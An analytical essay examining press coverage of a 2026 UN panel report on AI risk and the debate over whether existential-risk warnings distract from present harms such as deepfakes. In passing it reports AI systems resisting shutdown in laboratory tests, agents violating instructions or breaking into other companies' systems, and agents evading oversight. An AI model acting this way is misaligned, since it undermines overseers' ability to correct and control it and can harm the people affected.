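Newspaper readers learn about an assessment mostly from press coverage, so it matters how much of the alarm comes from the report and how much other people add. The UN Panel's executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The panel uses stronger language in the section on AI agents, where it writes that these agents represent a change that "demands action" so that society doesn't build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is close to a recommendation, and the panel isn't supposed to make recommendations.

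Two Pakistani outlets therefore had good grounds for their headlines: The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) and Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026). Both headlines kept the panel's uncertainty by using "may" or "could", but they also used one sentence of the summary to represent the whole document.

Other headlines emphasized the speed of change. Engadget ran *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), and The National ran *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026). Xinhua's headline, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), was the most neutral, although the article beneath it quotes Bengio at length on catastrophic harm. The news agency dpa-AFX based its headline, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study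 Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026), on Maria Ressa's statement in the press release that the risks "are too high".

The strangest wording belongs to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. It is only the page's title tag, which browsers usually show on a tab and search engines often show in their results. The headline on the page itself is calm, and the Reuters story beneath it says nothing about harm to science. Bengio had said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and somebody, or some piece of software, apparently jumbled the sentence. (The Express Tribune also ran a Reuters story that day, so two editors gave readers quite different impressions of what seems to be the same reporting.)

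Most of the exaggeration came from changing one idea, that nobody can guarantee AI will behave well. The table also includes the opening of the story by Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster.

| Where it appeared | What the wording came to |
|---|---|
| The report's executive summary | No scientific guarantee that AI agents "will not violate instructions" |
| Bengio in the press release | Science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" |
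| Rudaw's first sentence | No scientific guarantee that AI "will remain under human control" |
| The Jerusalem Post's first sentence | The panel warned of "no guarantees" against catastrophic harm |
| The Jerusalem Post's title tag | AI could cause catastrophic harm "to science" |

Bengio made the biggest change in the press release, before any journalist was involved, when he went from AI agents violating their instructions to catastrophe. An agent violates its instructions even if it only deletes the wrong file, which is far from a catastrophe. Reuters then attributed Bengio's claim to the whole panel. Rudaw also reported in its opening paragraph that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, but left out that this happened in laboratories, which the executive summary mentions.

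The UN's communications staff contributed to the hype. UN News (2026) used the subheading "Better world or catastrophic harm?", and the official web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the "central warning" as being that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities. That fairly summarizes one theme, but the panel's executive summary doesn't rank its warnings and gives a good deal of space to unequal access and what AI needs to be useful.

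At the launch, Ressa offered reporters three headlines of her own: the pace isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control isn't guaranteed. According to the United Nations transcript, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people from different backgrounds had to agree on it. That is a reasonable defence of the report but a weak one for the press release, which didn't need their agreement. Bengio was more cautious in person than in writing. He said that companies might "hit a wall" next month or progress might continue exponentially, and that he couldn't predict which.

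Ten reporters asked questions, mostly about topics such as the concentration of computing power, the Global South, journalism and jobs. Only one, from Agence France-Presse, raised the end of humanity. She suggested that the panel should perhaps be allowed to warn of it, which would have been a stronger warning than the panel had given. Bengio replied that scientists and politicians should keep their jobs separate.

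None of these headlines mentions a present harm. The panel had reported an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. It had also reported that a British charity assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. Its executive summary describes such harms before catastrophic ones. Their absence from the headlines slightly supports the critics who complain of distraction. But the calm headlines about regulation left out these children too, so a fixation on catastrophe can't be the only reason. A handful of headlines also can't show how the press as a whole behaved.

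### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The best-known statement of the distraction argument is a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that critics make in such articles:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
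2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it does distract.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would then distract anyone. They find that investment has increased but find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase, and they add that the new money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

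They attribute executives' prominence to the power and wealth those executives already had. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. This is a good reply to the claim that warnings are the main source of the executives' influence. It doesn't rule out that warnings add to that influence, and Ball's account of Hinton's interview suggests they may.

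Their evidence against the claim about companies' framing has become less convincing. They cite Google's response to biased images from its Gemini model in early 2024, when its chief executive called the images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, as evidence that companies worry about immediate harms. But a company's reaction to an embarrassment doesn't show what it tells legislators. By September 2026, several of the most powerful people in the industry were also talking publicly about existential risk at the same time. That makes it much harder to deny that company leaders sometimes frame the debate around existential risk, though it remains unclear whether this reduces attention to present harms.

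The reports' defenders have a stronger case on legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. Joe Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These actions suggest that talk of extinction did not distract either politician from present harms.

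Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum. They think concern about extinction may even strengthen the case for regulating AI now. But they admit that "some distraction" is possible and that risks sometimes compete for the same effort. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. They call the charge "largely unsupported" rather than false.

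Two of them had a stake in the subject. Risto Uuk worked for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and Carina Prunkl later became a lead writer of the 2026 edition. That edition cites the paper for the sceptical view, even though the paper argues mostly against the sceptics. These ties don't affect the paper's logic, which readers can check for themselves.

### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

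The most direct test of the distraction charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

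They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

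In the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had just read. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines, with an asterisk marking those that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
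|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the last row shows any sign of distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter a little less, and the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that result. Judging by the published estimate and p-value, the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely.

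The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat of the second. In the second, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement from each category of outcome, while in the third everyone rated all the statements. Considering a long list of AI's harms may have made the ordinary ones harder for participants to overlook.

In the experiment in the top row, reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. This supports the hype argument's claim that warnings make AI seem powerful, but it doesn't show that those people would have invested in AI or deferred to its makers.

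The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It also objects that Hoes described fears of extinction as "sci-fi doom", though her wording makes the result more believable, because she evidently didn't want to defend those fears. Hoes was more careful about the finding, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

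Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages about AI and found that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation. If so, those messages never distracted the public much. Coxon's posts have since shown that a warning about extinction can attract enormous attention, at least briefly.

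### Money, ministers' time and law

A survey experiment can't settle the most important version of the charge. Hoes and Gilardi asked people directly about immediate harms, which reminded them that those harms exist. Nobody gives a distracted minister that reminder. The participants also had no budget or parliamentary time to divide, so they could worry more about everything without having to give anything up.

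Institutions do have to choose what to work on, but present harms can get a smaller share of their attention and still get more of it in total. Suppose a ministry spends 100 hours a month on AI, 60 of them on present harms. An assessment then alarms the minister, who raises the total to 150 hours and gives half to present harms. The share spent on present harms falls from 60% to 50%, but the hours rise from 60 to 75. If the total had stayed at 100, the same split would have cut the hours to 50. Critics who cite shares and defenders who cite totals can therefore both describe the ministry accurately and still disagree about whether it was distracted.

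Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations, and Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. This is evidence against a collapse in support, but it can't show how much those organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. A better study would follow individual funders over several years and check whether their grants for work on present harms fell when their spending on severe risks rose.

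Evidence is mixed on whether the reports draw officials' time away from present harms. The critics' clearest example is the British AI Security Institute's decision not to work on bias, though the government may have just preferred to work on crime and national security. Swoboda and colleagues defend the Bletchley summit's emphasis on existential risk by noting that climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison holds only if AI's present harms are local, which is doubtful because the same chatbot is available in most countries.

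The 2026 edition's narrower scope definitely reduces official attention to bias and the environment. But recent legislation is evidence against the charge that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Legislators in several places have acted on deepfakes and companion chatbots during the years when those warnings were loudest.

Academics may also distract themselves from present harms. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 argument by Vinsel that scholars who publicly deplore technology's harms often study the latest hyped inventions instead, before they are widely used or hurting anyone. That criticism applies to some who complain about distraction as well as to those who study extinction.

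### Rules that serve both concerns

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm, whichever one persuaded a government to adopt them. If developers had to report serious incidents, the reports would cover both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself and an AI agent that broke into another company's systems. The United Nations panel does not recommend this outright, but it compares incident databases to established practice in other high-risk industries. It also notes that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". An auditor with proper access to a model could check it for both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

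The overlap has limits. A law that covers only the largest models would miss a small app that makes sexual deepfakes. Newsom objected to the bill he vetoed partly because it had this narrow scope. Labelling synthetic images might help the people shown in them but would do nothing about an agent that evades oversight. A legislature with time for one AI bill could write broad rules on testing and reporting, but would still have to decide which models to cover and what auditors should look for first.
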